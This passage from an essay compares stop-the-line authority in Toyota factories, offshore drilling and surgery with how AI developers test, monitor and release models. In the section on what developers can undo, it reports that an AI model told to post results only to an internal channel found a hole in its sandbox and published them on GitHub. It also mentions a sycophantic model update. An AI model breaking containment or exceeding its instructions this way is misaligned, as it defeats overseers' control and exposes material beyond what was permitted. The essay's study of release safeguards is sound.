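# Stop-the-line authority from manufacturing and surgery as a model for AI launches

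## What it means to stop the line, and how an AI model is released

Stop-the-line authority is the right of frontline workers to halt work when they suspect a problem, without first getting a manager's consent. Car factories, hospitals and offshore rigs all have versions of it. AI companies face a similar situation shortly before a release, when someone testing the new model by hand thinks something is wrong with it even though every measurement looks good. Should that person's word be enough to delay the release while others investigate?

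OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a developer's own account of such a case. In April 2025 the company, which makes ChatGPT, launched an update to its GPT-4o model even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. It withdrew the update within days. The testers' impressions were weaker evidence before the launch than they seem in hindsight. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, pointed out that weird models are common during development and that testers can convince themselves either that a model is fine or that it isn't. The newsletter added, "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" Few models would ship on time if every odd impression could hold up a release, but if none can, hands-on testing counts only when a metric already agrees with it.

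### Stopping, and four things that resemble it

A worker can stop the line on suspicion alone, before anyone has shown a defect. The usual model is Toyota's andon cord, which an assembly worker pulls to signal a problem and which can stop the line. AnnMarie Papa, a nursing director in Philadelphia, described the hospital version to HealthLeaders as empowering any member of staff "to literally stop a procedure right in its tracks". In *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, an interview study in Romanian hospitals, an intensive care nurse said that when a label does not match a chart, or a patient does not match a wristband, "I stop and ask for confirmation". Staff there accepted the delay in order to be certain. The errors they prevented this way never entered the hospitals' incident systems.

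Calling for help is weaker than stopping the line, because work continues while help arrives. Some systems turn a call into a stop if nobody resolves the problem in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors the company's models during training and testing. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it calls for help by paging the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

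A report to a manager passes on information and leaves the decision to the manager. A programme's name is a poor guide to whether staff can stop work or only report a concern. VA's *Stop the Line for Patient Safety Initiative*, which the US veterans' health service began in 2013, is mainly a campaign to get employees to speak up and report risks, with protection from retribution. Brigham and Women's Faulkner Hospital's *Stop the Line process designed to protect patients* lets anyone on the staff intervene at once, and the hospital expects the person giving care to stop and respond. The hospital previously called its policy the "Escalation: Chain of Command Process". Among AI developers, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists "employee escalation", along with automated monitoring and user feedback, among the ways a possible safety incident may come to light. This is a reporting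 channel, and the framework does not provide for holding a release when an employee uses it.

Someone with a veto can decide whether a product ships, while someone who stops the line can only force a delay and a check before somebody else decides. Under the same framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, unless further measures bring it down. A tester's stop would come before that judgment, require less evidence, and bind the company for much less time.

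The right to refuse dangerous work covers only the worker's own task. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, lists four conditions. The worker must, where possible, have asked the employer to remove the danger without success, and must genuinely believe that the danger is imminent. A reasonable person would have to agree that the danger of death or serious injury is real, and there must be too little time to correct it through an inspection or another regular enforcement channel. The worker then stays on site until the employer orders them to leave, and colleagues may carry on with the same job. Similarly, an AI tester who refused to work on a troubling model would not change its launch date.

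### The five parts of a stop rule

Any rule that grants stop-the-line authority has to specify who may stop the work, on what grounds, how much of it stops, for how long, and who restarts it. US offshore oil and gas regulations, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal regulations), cover most of this in a few paragraphs and call the right "stop-work authority". Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* defines the term generally as permission for any employee at any level to halt a job when a hazardous situation appears imminent.

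Offshore, all personnel may stop work "without fear of reprisal". Hospitals can extend this authority further, as Brigham and Women's Faulkner Hospital does by including students and volunteers.

Offshore, the grounds for stopping work are an imminent risk or danger, which the eCFR defines as any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The standard is objective, but nobody has to prove that harm will follow. The company Leeds West Groups sets a lower bar in its guidance, which lets employees stop work if they feel something is unsafe, without diagnosing the fault.

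The offshore rule applies to the work that is creating the danger. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, while the person in charge of the job makes sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way, because an abrupt halt can also be hazardous.

The offshore halt has no time limit and lasts until there is no danger. Other rules set a time limit, so they need a default for when it expires without an answer. In OpenAI's 30-minute procedure, the default is to pause.

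Offshore, one designated person on the facility, called the ultimate work authority, decides when stopped work may restart. The crew member who stopped the job therefore cannot keep it stopped. Someone must record the restart decision in writing as soon as practicable. In its August post, OpenAI did not say who decides when an activity paused after an alarm may resume.

These parts trade off against one another. The work lost to a false stop, meaning a halt after which nobody finds a defect, is roughly the amount of work halted multiplied by the length of the halt. A company can accept weak grounds from many people if each stop is small and short, but it will want stronger grounds if one person can halt all work indefinitely.

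### From training to launch

Applying stop-the-line authority to AI requires knowing which process would be stopped. OpenAI's 2025 account describes the release process well enough to use here, though it covers only one company and mostly updates to an existing product.

A language model is a large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across a huge body of writing. OpenAI then fine-tunes this base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. After that, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

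The ratings come from reward signals. OpenAI's cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Changing only the weight given to each signal can change which answer is rated higher. In an invented example that uses a simple weighted sum, a blunt answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.66. If accuracy counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

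OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model, called the release candidate, which it proposes for launch. Changes that looked beneficial one at a time can do harm together, which is one reason to test the whole candidate again.

Testing starts with offline evaluations, in which the developer runs the model on fixed sets of prompts without involving users. The prompts cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. An offline evaluation can find only the kinds of fault that its prompts bring out and its scoring measures.

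Hands-on expert testing is supposed to catch the rest. Experienced staff use the model and judge how it behaves, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". A qualitative flag is a concern from this testing that no existing metric confirms.

Safety evaluations test whether a model clears a minimum bar, and a failure can block the launch. In 2025 OpenAI's evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and also covered the model's answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide. OpenAI checked whether its most advanced models would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red-teamed them, meaning that people inside and outside the company attacked them to find weaknesses. It also tested for hallucination (confident falsehood) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

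If the candidate passes, the developer gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares it with the old version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test measures what users like over a short period, which may differ from what is good for them.

A staged rollout can look the same from outside, since it also begins with a small share of users and expands. But by then the company has decided to launch and is watching for trouble as it goes. The rollout ends in full launch, when everyone the developer means to serve has the model. The GPT-4o update took two days to reach that point. A rollback reverses the launch by returning users to the previous version. OpenAI's took around 24 hours because the company, like the offshore crew, had to stop in an orderly way, keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults.

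### What OpenAI had changed by 2026

OpenAI's documents from 2026 show a longer process, with more checks before anyone outside the company uses the model. One new check is meant to narrow the gap between test prompts and real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI took recent conversations, removed the old model's reply, had the candidate write a new one and searched the results for unwanted behaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst errors were around tenfold, and the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It would help a tester who is uneasy about something common that somebody has thought to look for. The study tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour and searched for new ones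 only within misalignment, so a subtle fault of tone could still go unnoticed.

Use by the company's own staff has also become a release stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works alone for long periods. After it did things during limited internal use that existing evaluations had not captured, OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and restored limited access. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI added "blocking alignment evaluations" (tests of whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits) and a first period of restricted access before the model, its September 2026 flagship, went into wider internal use as a coding agent. Lehane (2026) described the evaluations as a mandatory gate in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and was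 arguing for legislation, but his account matches the system card's.

OpenAI also changed how it rolled out the model, staging both who could use it and what they could use it for. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers following "in the coming days". Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would watch how the model performed with that group before widening access. After launch, monitoring software checks the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task automatically.

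In May 2025 OpenAI also promised to block launches on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. The gates it later described for Astra rely on evaluations and automated monitoring. They give a company more points at which it can stop, but leave open whether one tester's unease is enough reason to do so.

### What a developer can and cannot undo

The later a halt comes, the more it leaves behind.

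| Stage | Can the developer undo it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data and reward signals; reinforcement learning | Yes, by training again from an earlier saved version | Lost time and computing cost |
| Offline evaluations, expert testing, safety evaluations | Yes, if the model cannot reach outside systems | Anything the model did outside the test |
| A/B test and staged rollout | Yes, by switching users back | Conversations and actions that have already happened |
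| Full launch on the developer's own servers | Yes, by rollback | The same, for far more people |
| Publication of the weights | No | Every copy that anyone has downloaded |

The row on testing includes a condition because models can now use tools and connect to networks, so a test can have effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one exercise only to an internal Slack channel. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to a public GitHub page for a competition in training small language models. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

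Publishing a model's weights is clearly irreversible. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can swap the version, restrict a feature or switch the model off. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own hardware, alter it, remove its refusals and share copies. The developer can take down the download page and publish a better version, but it cannot recall the first one, so a right to stop the line has to take effect before the weights are published.

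A developer can roll back a model that runs only on its own servers, but the rollback can't undo the effects of bad advice users have already acted on, or take back a working method of breaking into a computer system that the model gave them.

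## The Toyota andon system from the pull of the cord to the restart

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who suspects a problem can pull a cord without asking anyone. The car keeps moving until its work cycle ends, which takes less than a minute, and then the line stops unless someone has dealt with the problem. Toyota calls this signalling system andon, from the Japanese word for a paper lantern. Other car makers have copied it, and so have hospitals such as Virginia Mason in Seattle. Copying the cord is easier than making sure that someone always comes when a worker pulls it.

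### One pull, step by step

*The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC report, describes a cord pull at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Laura Wilshire, who worked on one of the trim lines, found a problem with a seat belt fitting on a Camry and pulled a cord. Five colleagues gathered round, and they soon saw why the fitting would not screw in properly and fixed it.

A worker does not need to know the cause of a problem before pulling the cord. Mark Graban, a consultant who visited Toyota City in 2012, reports in Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* that Toyota expects workers to pull it if they only suspect a problem. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, quotes the Georgetown plant's website, which said that workers also pulled the cord when they could not keep up with the line, had trouble with a part, or needed the team leader's help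 for any other reason. In many pulls, therefore, the worker is not reporting a defect in the car.

The cord is a rope that runs along the line just above the workers' heads. Some plants have replaced it with buttons at waist height (Lean Blog, *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons*, 2014) because Toyota wanted less clutter overhead and something easier to reach. The signal works the same way with either device.

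When a worker pulls the cord, the workstation's number lights up yellow on an overhead signboard and a tune plays, but the line keeps moving. The team leader, who has no station to run, reads the number and goes there. Graban counted roughly one leader for every eight workers and saw leaders arrive within seconds.

Team leaders have to respond quickly. Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, and his co-author Meier estimate that the line stops perhaps 5 to 30 seconds after a worker pulls the cord. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* takes this figure from their book *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*. How long the leader has depends on when the worker notices the problem. On a 55-second cycle, a worker who pulls the cord after 40 seconds leaves the leader 15 seconds before the line stops.

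If the two of them fix the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again. The light goes back to green, and nobody else on the line has had to stop. Miller notes in *Fixed Position Stop System* that sometimes there is nothing to fix, and the leader just helps a worker who has fallen behind catch up.

If the problem is still there when the car reaches the end of the cycle, which Toyota calls the fixed position, the light turns red and the line stops. The line also stops there if no leader has come, so a manager cannot keep it running by ignoring the signal. OpenAI's 30-minute procedure for security alarms likewise defaults to stopping when time runs out. Miller says that if someone's safety is in danger, the line should stop at once, wherever the car is.

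On its virtual factory tour, Toyota tells visitors that work won't resume until the problem is resolved. The restart thus depends on whether the problem is fixed, whereas the US offshore rule leaves the decision to a designated person. An alarm warns everyone that the line is about to move. Liker and Meier compare what follows to traffic at a green light, where cars pull away one after another and it takes a while before all of them are moving. Workers similarly need time to get back into rhythm, so even a very short stop loses more time than the seconds the line stands still.

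### Why the line runs on, and how far a stop spreads

Toyota explained the delay in an April 1992 booklet on its production system, quoted at length in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*. The delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem. It also means that if the line does halt, every workstation stops at the same point, the end of "one complete job".

If the line could stop at any point, it would interrupt everyone in the middle of a task. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* lists incorrect assembly as a likely result. Miller gives the example of a worker who has tightened only some of the critical bolts when the line stops and forgets the rest when it restarts. Stopping the line immediately for a problem at one station could therefore create defects at dozens of others.

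Miller also thinks the delay makes workers more willing to pull the cord. People hesitate to ask a question they fear is stupid if it will idle hundreds of colleagues. When they know the leader will probably clear the signal in time, they raise smaller doubts and do so earlier. Miller is an experienced consultant and his argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

Buffers of cars between segments of the line limit how far a stop spreads. A long assembly line winds through the building in straight segments joined by U-shaped turns, and Toyota keeps a few cars at each turn. When one segment stops, the next keeps working on the cars in the buffer. Liker and Meier put the buffers at no more than about ten minutes in total, or about eleven cars at one car every 55 seconds. A half-minute stop can end before it affects the next segment, but a long one eventually reaches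 it.

Toyota could confine longer stops by storing more cars, but it keeps the stock small because, as Miller points out, extra stock between steps hides problems. The next step can continue as normal when the one before it fails.

A stop therefore happens later and affects less of the factory than in the popular picture, in which any worker can halt the whole plant with one tug. Toyota has contributed to the confusion. Toyota UK Magazine's *Andon* (2016) said that activating the alert "automatically halts production". In 2021 a reader asked how this fit with the Georgetown plant's website, where Toyota had described the andon as "more of an alert system". Toyota's UK staff answered that both were essentially correct, because the pull alerts the team leader and the line stops if nobody can deal with the issue in the time allowed.

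The worker still has full authority to stop the line, but a mistaken suspicion usually leads only to a short visit from a team leader.

### Looms, lamps and Ford's stop rope

The principle behind the andon is older than Toyota's cars. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, who founded the Toyota group, built a power loom that stopped itself when a thread broke. An ordinary power loom kept weaving spoiled cloth until somebody noticed, so each one needed watching. Stopping automatically also saved labour, since one person could look after several of Toyoda's Type G looms of 1924. Toyota calls the principle jidoka, or autonomation, and defines it as preventing defective products by stopping a machine automatically when something abnormal happens.

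The andon extended jidoka to faults that people notice. In Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?*, Graban traces the first one to an engine machining line at Toyota's Honsha plant, citing a book by Takehiko Harada about the Toyota executive Taiichi Ohno. A separate timeline dates Toyota's first andon lights to 1957. In Harada's account, workers pressed a button when they thought they would not finish a job in time. The light turned yellow, and then red if they had not caught up by the stopping point. Toyota soon extended the lights to automated lines, where the yellow light came on by itself if a part failed to move on as expected.

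Ohno later defined the three colours in the glossary of his book *Toyota Production System*. Green means normal running, yellow means a worker wants help to adjust something, and red means the line has to stop for a repair. He added that "workers should not be afraid to stop the line."

Decades earlier, workers at Ford's River Rouge complex in Dearborn, Michigan, could halt a conveyor by pulling an overhead cord, as Edwin Norwood's 1931 book on the company describes. They were free to do this, and Ford expected it of them. The pull lit a numbered lamp in a control room. According to a passage from the book on Michel Baudin's blog (2013), if the workers sent an all-clear within two minutes, a siren sounded and the conveyor moved again. Otherwise, a mechanic went to find the cause. Either way, the operator logged the place and length of the stop.

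Ford's rope at River Rouge looked almost the same as Toyota's cord, but it stopped the conveyor first, and help was sent only if the stop continued. Toyota's cord calls for help, and the line stops only if the help fails or comes too late. Toyota executives studied River Rouge in 1950 and may have picked up the idea there, though Graban found no proof of this.

### How often workers pull the cord

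Two very different figures circulate for cord pulls at Toyota's Georgetown plant, 5,000 a day and 2,000 a week. Miller took the larger one from the virtual tour on the plant's own website, which gave it as a daily average.

*Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess*, Tierney's Detroit News report from around 2004, gave 2,500 pulls a shift at the same plant. Over two shifts a day, that matches the 5,000 on the website. The smaller figure comes from Schifferes' 2007 BBC report, which also gave the Ford number that writers on manufacturing often compare with it. Schifferes did not say who had counted the pulls at either plant.

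| Plant | Reported pulls | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota, Georgetown | About 5,000 a day | Toyota's website, quoted by Miller |
| Toyota, Georgetown | 2,500 a shift | Tierney, around 2004 |
| Toyota, Georgetown | 2,000 a week | Schifferes, 2007 |
| Ford, Dearborn | 2 a week | Schifferes, 2007 |
| GM, Oshawa | 17 a day, with a target of 6 | A supervisor, quoted by Tierney |

At 5,000 pulls a day, a five-day week has 25,000, more than twelve times the BBC's figure. A change in output between 2004 and 2007 is unlikely to explain the gap. The BBC's figure may cover only part of the plant, or somebody may have written "week" for "day" and rounded. The higher figure is more credible because it appeared on Toyota's own site and Tierney's number agrees with it. But both numbers probably came from the plant's staff, so their agreement adds less support than independent counts would.

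The public figures come from plant tours and newspapers and are about twenty years old. Toyota could presumably give better ones. Rockwell Automation's *Andon Solution Delivers Better Decision Making at Toyota* describes new andon software for Toyota's British factories that keeps a history for later analysis.

### What the stops cost

The plant's website also listed an output of 2,000 vehicles a day and a pace of one vehicle every 55 seconds. With 5,000 pulls a day, workers pulled the cord an average of 2.5 times per vehicle.

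At 55 seconds a car, one line would need more than 30 hours to build a day's 2,000 cars, so the plant must have had more than one. If it had two lines, each running for seven and a half hours on each of two shifts, each line would build about 490 cars a shift and the plant about 1,960 a day, close to Toyota's figure. Each line would also have about 1,250 cord pulls a shift, or one every 22 seconds.

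At that rate the line could not stop for every pull. Even if each stop lasted ten seconds, the line would stand still for almost three and a half hours of a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. Tierney reported that stoppages at Georgetown totaled six to eight minutes a shift. A line would have built seven to nine cars in that time, or 1.3% to 1.8% of its output.

Nobody in these accounts counted the stops, but the total time stopped limits how many there could have been. If each line was stopped for seven minutes of the shift, the number of stops depends on how long a typical one lasted.

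| Average length of a stop | Stops per line per shift | Share of the 1,250 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 84 | 6.7% |
| 15 seconds | 28 | 2.2% |
| 30 seconds | 14 | 1.1% |
| 60 seconds | 7 | 0.6% |

So unless stops were extremely short, at least nine in ten cord pulls did not stop the line. If Tierney's minutes covered both lines combined, the shares would be half as large. The minutes may also leave out the time workers need to return to their normal pace, in which case the true loss is somewhat greater than 1.8%.

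The team leaders probably cost more than the stops. One leader for every eight workers adds an eighth to the number of people on the line. A hypothetical line of 400 workers would have 50 leaders. With 1,250 pulls a shift, each leader would get 25 calls, or one every 18 minutes. If each call takes half a minute, a leader spends 12.5 minutes of the shift answering them.

When leaders aren't answering calls, Toyota fills their time with training and with finding out why earlier calls happened, but they look idle to an accountant who sees only the calls. Harada warned against treating this apparent idleness as a reason to give them routine production work, because a leader who is busy at a station cannot come when called. Ohno told the people who supported the line to start moving as soon as the andon flashed.

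Toyota accepts the lost minutes partly because a defect costs more to repair later. As an illustration, the guide on Graban's 2012 visit said that Toyota's leaders might have to choose between losing $1 million now by stopping and $10 million later by not stopping. They sometimes let a known defect through and correct it afterwards, because workers can replace some parts, such as a faulty steering wheel, at the end of the line. The case for stopping early is much stronger when the next steps will cover the fault, as with a wiring harness that workers can't easily reach once other parts are installed over it.

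Leaving defects to be repaired after assembly can eventually force a plant to stop. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), Graban recalls that in July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of Stellantis, which makes Ram trucks, told analysts that too many of its American-built vehicles needed repairs after assembly. When the backlog gets bad enough, Tavares said, you have to stop the main plant and "clean the mess".

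Workers can also use stopped time to improve their jobs. On a tour of Toyota's truck plant in San Antonio, a visitor asked when such busy workers found time for this. The guides said they did it when the line was down or on paid overtime after the shift.

Gary Convis, who managed Georgetown when Tierney visited, thought it was a problem if the line ran at 100%, because "life isn't (perfect) like that". According to Miller, Ohno said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

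### Plants that had the cord without the response

Schifferes reported that workers at Ford's then-new truck plant in Dearborn pulled the cord twice a week, and he attributed this to "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. Ford's line is very unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota's, so most of the difference must come from how workers responded to the problems they saw. The exact ratio is unreliable because the Toyota figure is doubtful.

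Liker gave Graban a fuller account, which appears in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*. Ford worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and it created team leaders who stayed off the line so that they could answer calls. Ford's finance department then told the plant that its output and quality would be compared with those of Kentucky Truck, a sister plant that built the same series of trucks without such leaders. Ford would cut the role if the leaders did not prove their value, and eventually it did.

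That was a hard test for the leaders to pass. Their wages are a cost from the first day, but the benefit depends on workers believing that a pull will bring help, which takes time to learn. Liker thinks Ford's old habits prevailed, including seniority rules that let workers claim one another's jobs. He believes the approach would have worked with more time and better conditions, but admits he can't prove it. At Dearborn, buying the equipment and training the staff was not enough, but the case doesn't establish how much of the failure was due to mistrust and how much to the threat to the leaders' jobs.

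At General Motors' plant in Oshawa, near Toronto, management seems to have treated the pulls as the problem. A year and a half after the cords were installed, a supervisor told Tierney that workers used to pull them 17 times a day and that the plant was "now targeting six". A plant can reach such a target by fixing the causes of the pulls or by discouraging people from pulling, and the count is the same either way. Tierney saw a risk that workers would look less hard for faults.

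But Oshawa was also one of the best plants in North America and won J.D. Power's quality award for the continent in 2003. A low pull count is therefore poor evidence that a plant builds bad cars. It is better evidence of how the plant finds its problems, and Oshawa may have caught most of them through inspection or well-designed work.

General Motors also offers the best evidence that management's response can change. Graban was a young engineer at its engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, in the mid-1990s. A machining worker there told him that he wanted to stop the line for his quality checks but "management says to keep the line running." The plant then got a new manager, Larry Spiegel, who had learned Toyota's methods at NUMMI, a GM-Toyota joint venture in California. Spiegel told the 800 staff that the era of blaming workers was over. By Graban's account, the plant rose from among the worst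 to the top quarter within a few years.

NUMMI had gone through a similar change after 1984. It took over a failing General Motors plant, and under Toyota's management the plant's union workers began making good cars. Both plants changed much more than their rules on stopping the line, so neither case can show how much the cord alone helped. But both are evidence against the idea that American workers or their unions were the obstacle.

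This kind of improvement can fade. Graban read about sixty recent anonymous reviews by Ford workers on a public website. One from Louisville, posted in December 2025, read: "Only numbers matter not quality like they preach. The line doesn't stop." He warned that the sample was small and came from a site where people mostly write about pay and schedules, so it can't establish how the plants operate.

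Toyota ownership does not guarantee a response either. In 2019, an employee at a West Virginia plant of Hino, then a Toyota truck-making subsidiary, wrote that team leaders were normally covering a workstation because the plant was short of staff. A worker who signalled for help would have been calling someone who could not leave their post. Graban has seen the same failure in a hospital where "stop the line" calls went to an email inbox or a phone that sometimes switched to voicemail.

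Georgetown also had a lapse about three years before Tierney's report, when visiting experts noticed some sloppiness and the share of cars coming off the line without defects was falling. Some managers had grown overconfident, and recruits from the Detroit companies were not used to talking to line workers. A Toyota vice-president began spending hours each day on the factory floor to set an example, and the plant recovered.

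Some problems get past the line even when the andon response works. In 2010, during a crisis over the safety of its cars, Toyota's president stopped production of eight models at five North American plants. "I pulled the andon cord for our company," he explained in the Washington Post (quoted in The Systems Thinker, 2010). He wanted the company to concentrate on repairing cars that customers already owned.

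## How hospitals let any member of staff halt a procedure

Surgical teams halt an operation in two ways. They pause at set points in every case to confirm that they have the right patient and are ready to go on. Someone in the room can also call a halt at any other moment because something looks wrong, but that depends on one person deciding to interrupt colleagues.

The best-known surgical rules cover scheduled pauses in much more detail than unscheduled stops. Hospitals that wanted staff to stop work on their own judgment had to grant that authority separately. Virginia Mason in Seattle, which took the idea from Toyota's andon, gave it to every employee. In Michigan's intensive care units, a project gave it to nurses for one type of procedure.

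### The three pauses in the WHO checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist builds three pauses into an operation. The sign in comes before the anaesthetic, the time-out just before the first incision, and the sign out before the patient leaves the operating room. In its implementation manual, WHO (2009) recommends that each pause take no more than a minute.

At the sign in, the patient confirms their identity, the procedure, the site and their consent. The team checks that the surgeon has marked the site, that the anaesthetic equipment and drugs are ready, and that a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. The anaesthetist answers questions about allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of losing more than half a litre of blood. The surgeon does not have to be there, though WHO prefers it.

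At the time-out, everyone gives their name and role. Someone asks the room to stop and confirm the patient, the operation and the site, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the circulating nurse must each agree aloud. The team also confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics needed within the past hour. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the anaesthetist raises any worries about the patient, and the nurses report on sterility, equipment and any other concerns. At the sign-out, a nurse confirms the count of sponges, needles and instruments. If the count is wrong, the team searches the drapes, the rubbish and the wound, and takes an X-ray if necessary.

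One person, the checklist coordinator, runs all three pauses. The coordinator is often the circulating nurse but can be any clinician taking part. WHO writes that this person "can and should prevent the team from progressing" until the team has dealt with each step satisfactorily. WHO also warns that doing so may irritate colleagues and tells hospitals to choose the coordinator carefully.

The written right to hold up the operation thus belongs only to the coordinator and covers only the items on the list. WHO invites everyone else to voice concerns, but it does not give a scrub nurse the power to make the team wait over something that isn't on the list. The coordinator also does not settle every gap that the checks expose.

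| Problem found | What WHO expects | Who decides whether to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can confirm the patient's identity and consent | The team understands why | Everyone on the team, by agreement |
| No working pulse oximeter | Consider postponing; go ahead only to save life or limb | The surgeon and anaesthetist, with the team in agreement if they go ahead |
| Patient's airway is high-risk | Equipment and a capable assistant at the bedside | The anaesthetist |
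| Sterility indicator shows an unexpected result | Tell everyone and deal with it before the incision | WHO names nobody |
| Essential scans are missing | Obtain them | The surgeon |

Under WHO's guidance, the surgeon can decide alone to proceed without the scans, but in an emergency the whole team should agree before proceeding without an oximeter. This means that in principle any member of the team can hold up the operation by refusing, though WHO does not describe this as a right.

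Hospitals limit the pause in emergencies because delay can also harm a patient. Alberta Health Services' *Safe Surgery Checklist User Manual* lets the team judge whether taking time for the checklist would put the patient at greater risk than skipping parts of it. The *Comprehensive Surgical Checklist* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, requires all other activity to stop during the time-out except in a life-threatening emergency.

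### The Universal Protocol and its missing sentence

American hospitals also follow the Universal Protocol, a set of steps to prevent staff from operating on the wrong person or site or doing the wrong procedure. It comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and has three parts: checking the documents and equipment beforehand, marking the site, and a time-out.

The original time-out rule gave staff a broader power than WHO's checklist does. *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins* reproduces the rule, which has the team conduct the time-out in a "fail-safe" mode and not start surgery until it has resolved any questions or concerns. *Inside Time Out*, published by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, interprets this to mean that any member of the team could delay the operation over any concern. A Joint Commission poster puts the rule's sentence about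 resolving questions or concerns at the top of its time-out instructions.

The sentence has since lost much of its standing. Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025), which apply to office-based surgery from January 2026, include it in the rationale, an explanatory passage before the numbered requirements. Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which apply to hospitals from the same date, contain the same numbered requirements for the time-out but omit the rationale, including the sentence. They still require team members to agree, at a minimum, on the patient, the site and the procedure.

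The Joint Commission may not have meant to take anything away, since OR Manager (2025), a publication for operating-room managers, reported that the new hospital chapter introduced no new requirements. Still, the wording matters to a nurse who wants a rule to point to. She can keep the team from completing its time-out by withholding her agreement if she thinks the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee, but the three required points do not cover a worry that the patient looks feverish.

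The hospital chapter separately tells leaders to encourage internal reports of failures "without the risk of retaliation", but this covers reports only.

The Joint Commission's *Make Time for a Time Out* (2022) describes a physician who told the team to stop the surgery if anyone saw anything wrong. The writer considered it one of the most impressive time-outs they had seen. This is only one anecdote, but the writer's reaction suggests that not every team takes the right to stop a surgery for granted.

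### Why the scheduled pause does not replace the stop

A scheduled time-out removes much of the awkwardness of interrupting, because work has already stopped and somebody is asking for objections. A nurse with a doubt only has to answer, and if she is right the pause lasts longer. Once the operation is under way, she has to interrupt a colleague who is concentrating, before she knows whether she is right.

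The time-out before incision catches only what the team can notice at that moment. Between the incision and the sign out, an operation may run for hours without another scheduled check. The Joint Commission requires a new time-out when a different person performs a second procedure on the same patient, but otherwise any halt during that period depends on someone deciding to call it.

Like Toyota's fixed-position stop, the surgical time-out comes at a point where waiting usually does little harm. Halting safely is harder after the incision, because the team may first have to control bleeding or finish a step.

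A hospital must document that the team completed its time-out, so it can count time-outs. It does not have to record whether anyone objected, so if a nurse interrupts and the surgeon corrects the problem at once, there may be no record of the interruption.

### Virginia Mason's Patient Safety Alert

Virginia Mason's executives visited Toyota in 2002 and watched a worker stop the line. Cathie Furman, the hospital's head of quality, was struck that the people who came running did not shout at him. She thought that in a hospital, someone would have screamed at a nurse who did the same. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter of Kenney's 2011 book on the hospital, includes Furman's recollection that mistakes in health care were so common that some then feared "we would never get the line started again".

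Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, went ahead that year with a system called the Patient Safety Alert. He asked his senior executives to stop what they were doing and answer alerts in person, because he wanted staff to see them respond.

At first an alert had to concern a significant event, meaning actual harm or a near miss. Doctors objected that some harm is part of medicine, since surgery on a dirty wound, for example, often leads to infection. Executives and staff disagreed for so long about which events were significant that they delayed the repairs. In February 2005 the hospital dropped the threshold, treated any event that affected a patient's safety or wellbeing as an alert, and sorted alerts by colour.

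Furman and her colleague Robert Caplan described the procedure in a 2007 article, *Applying the Toyota Production System*. Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* summarised it, including the target time for resolving each colour of alert. The shares below come from Kenney's chapter.

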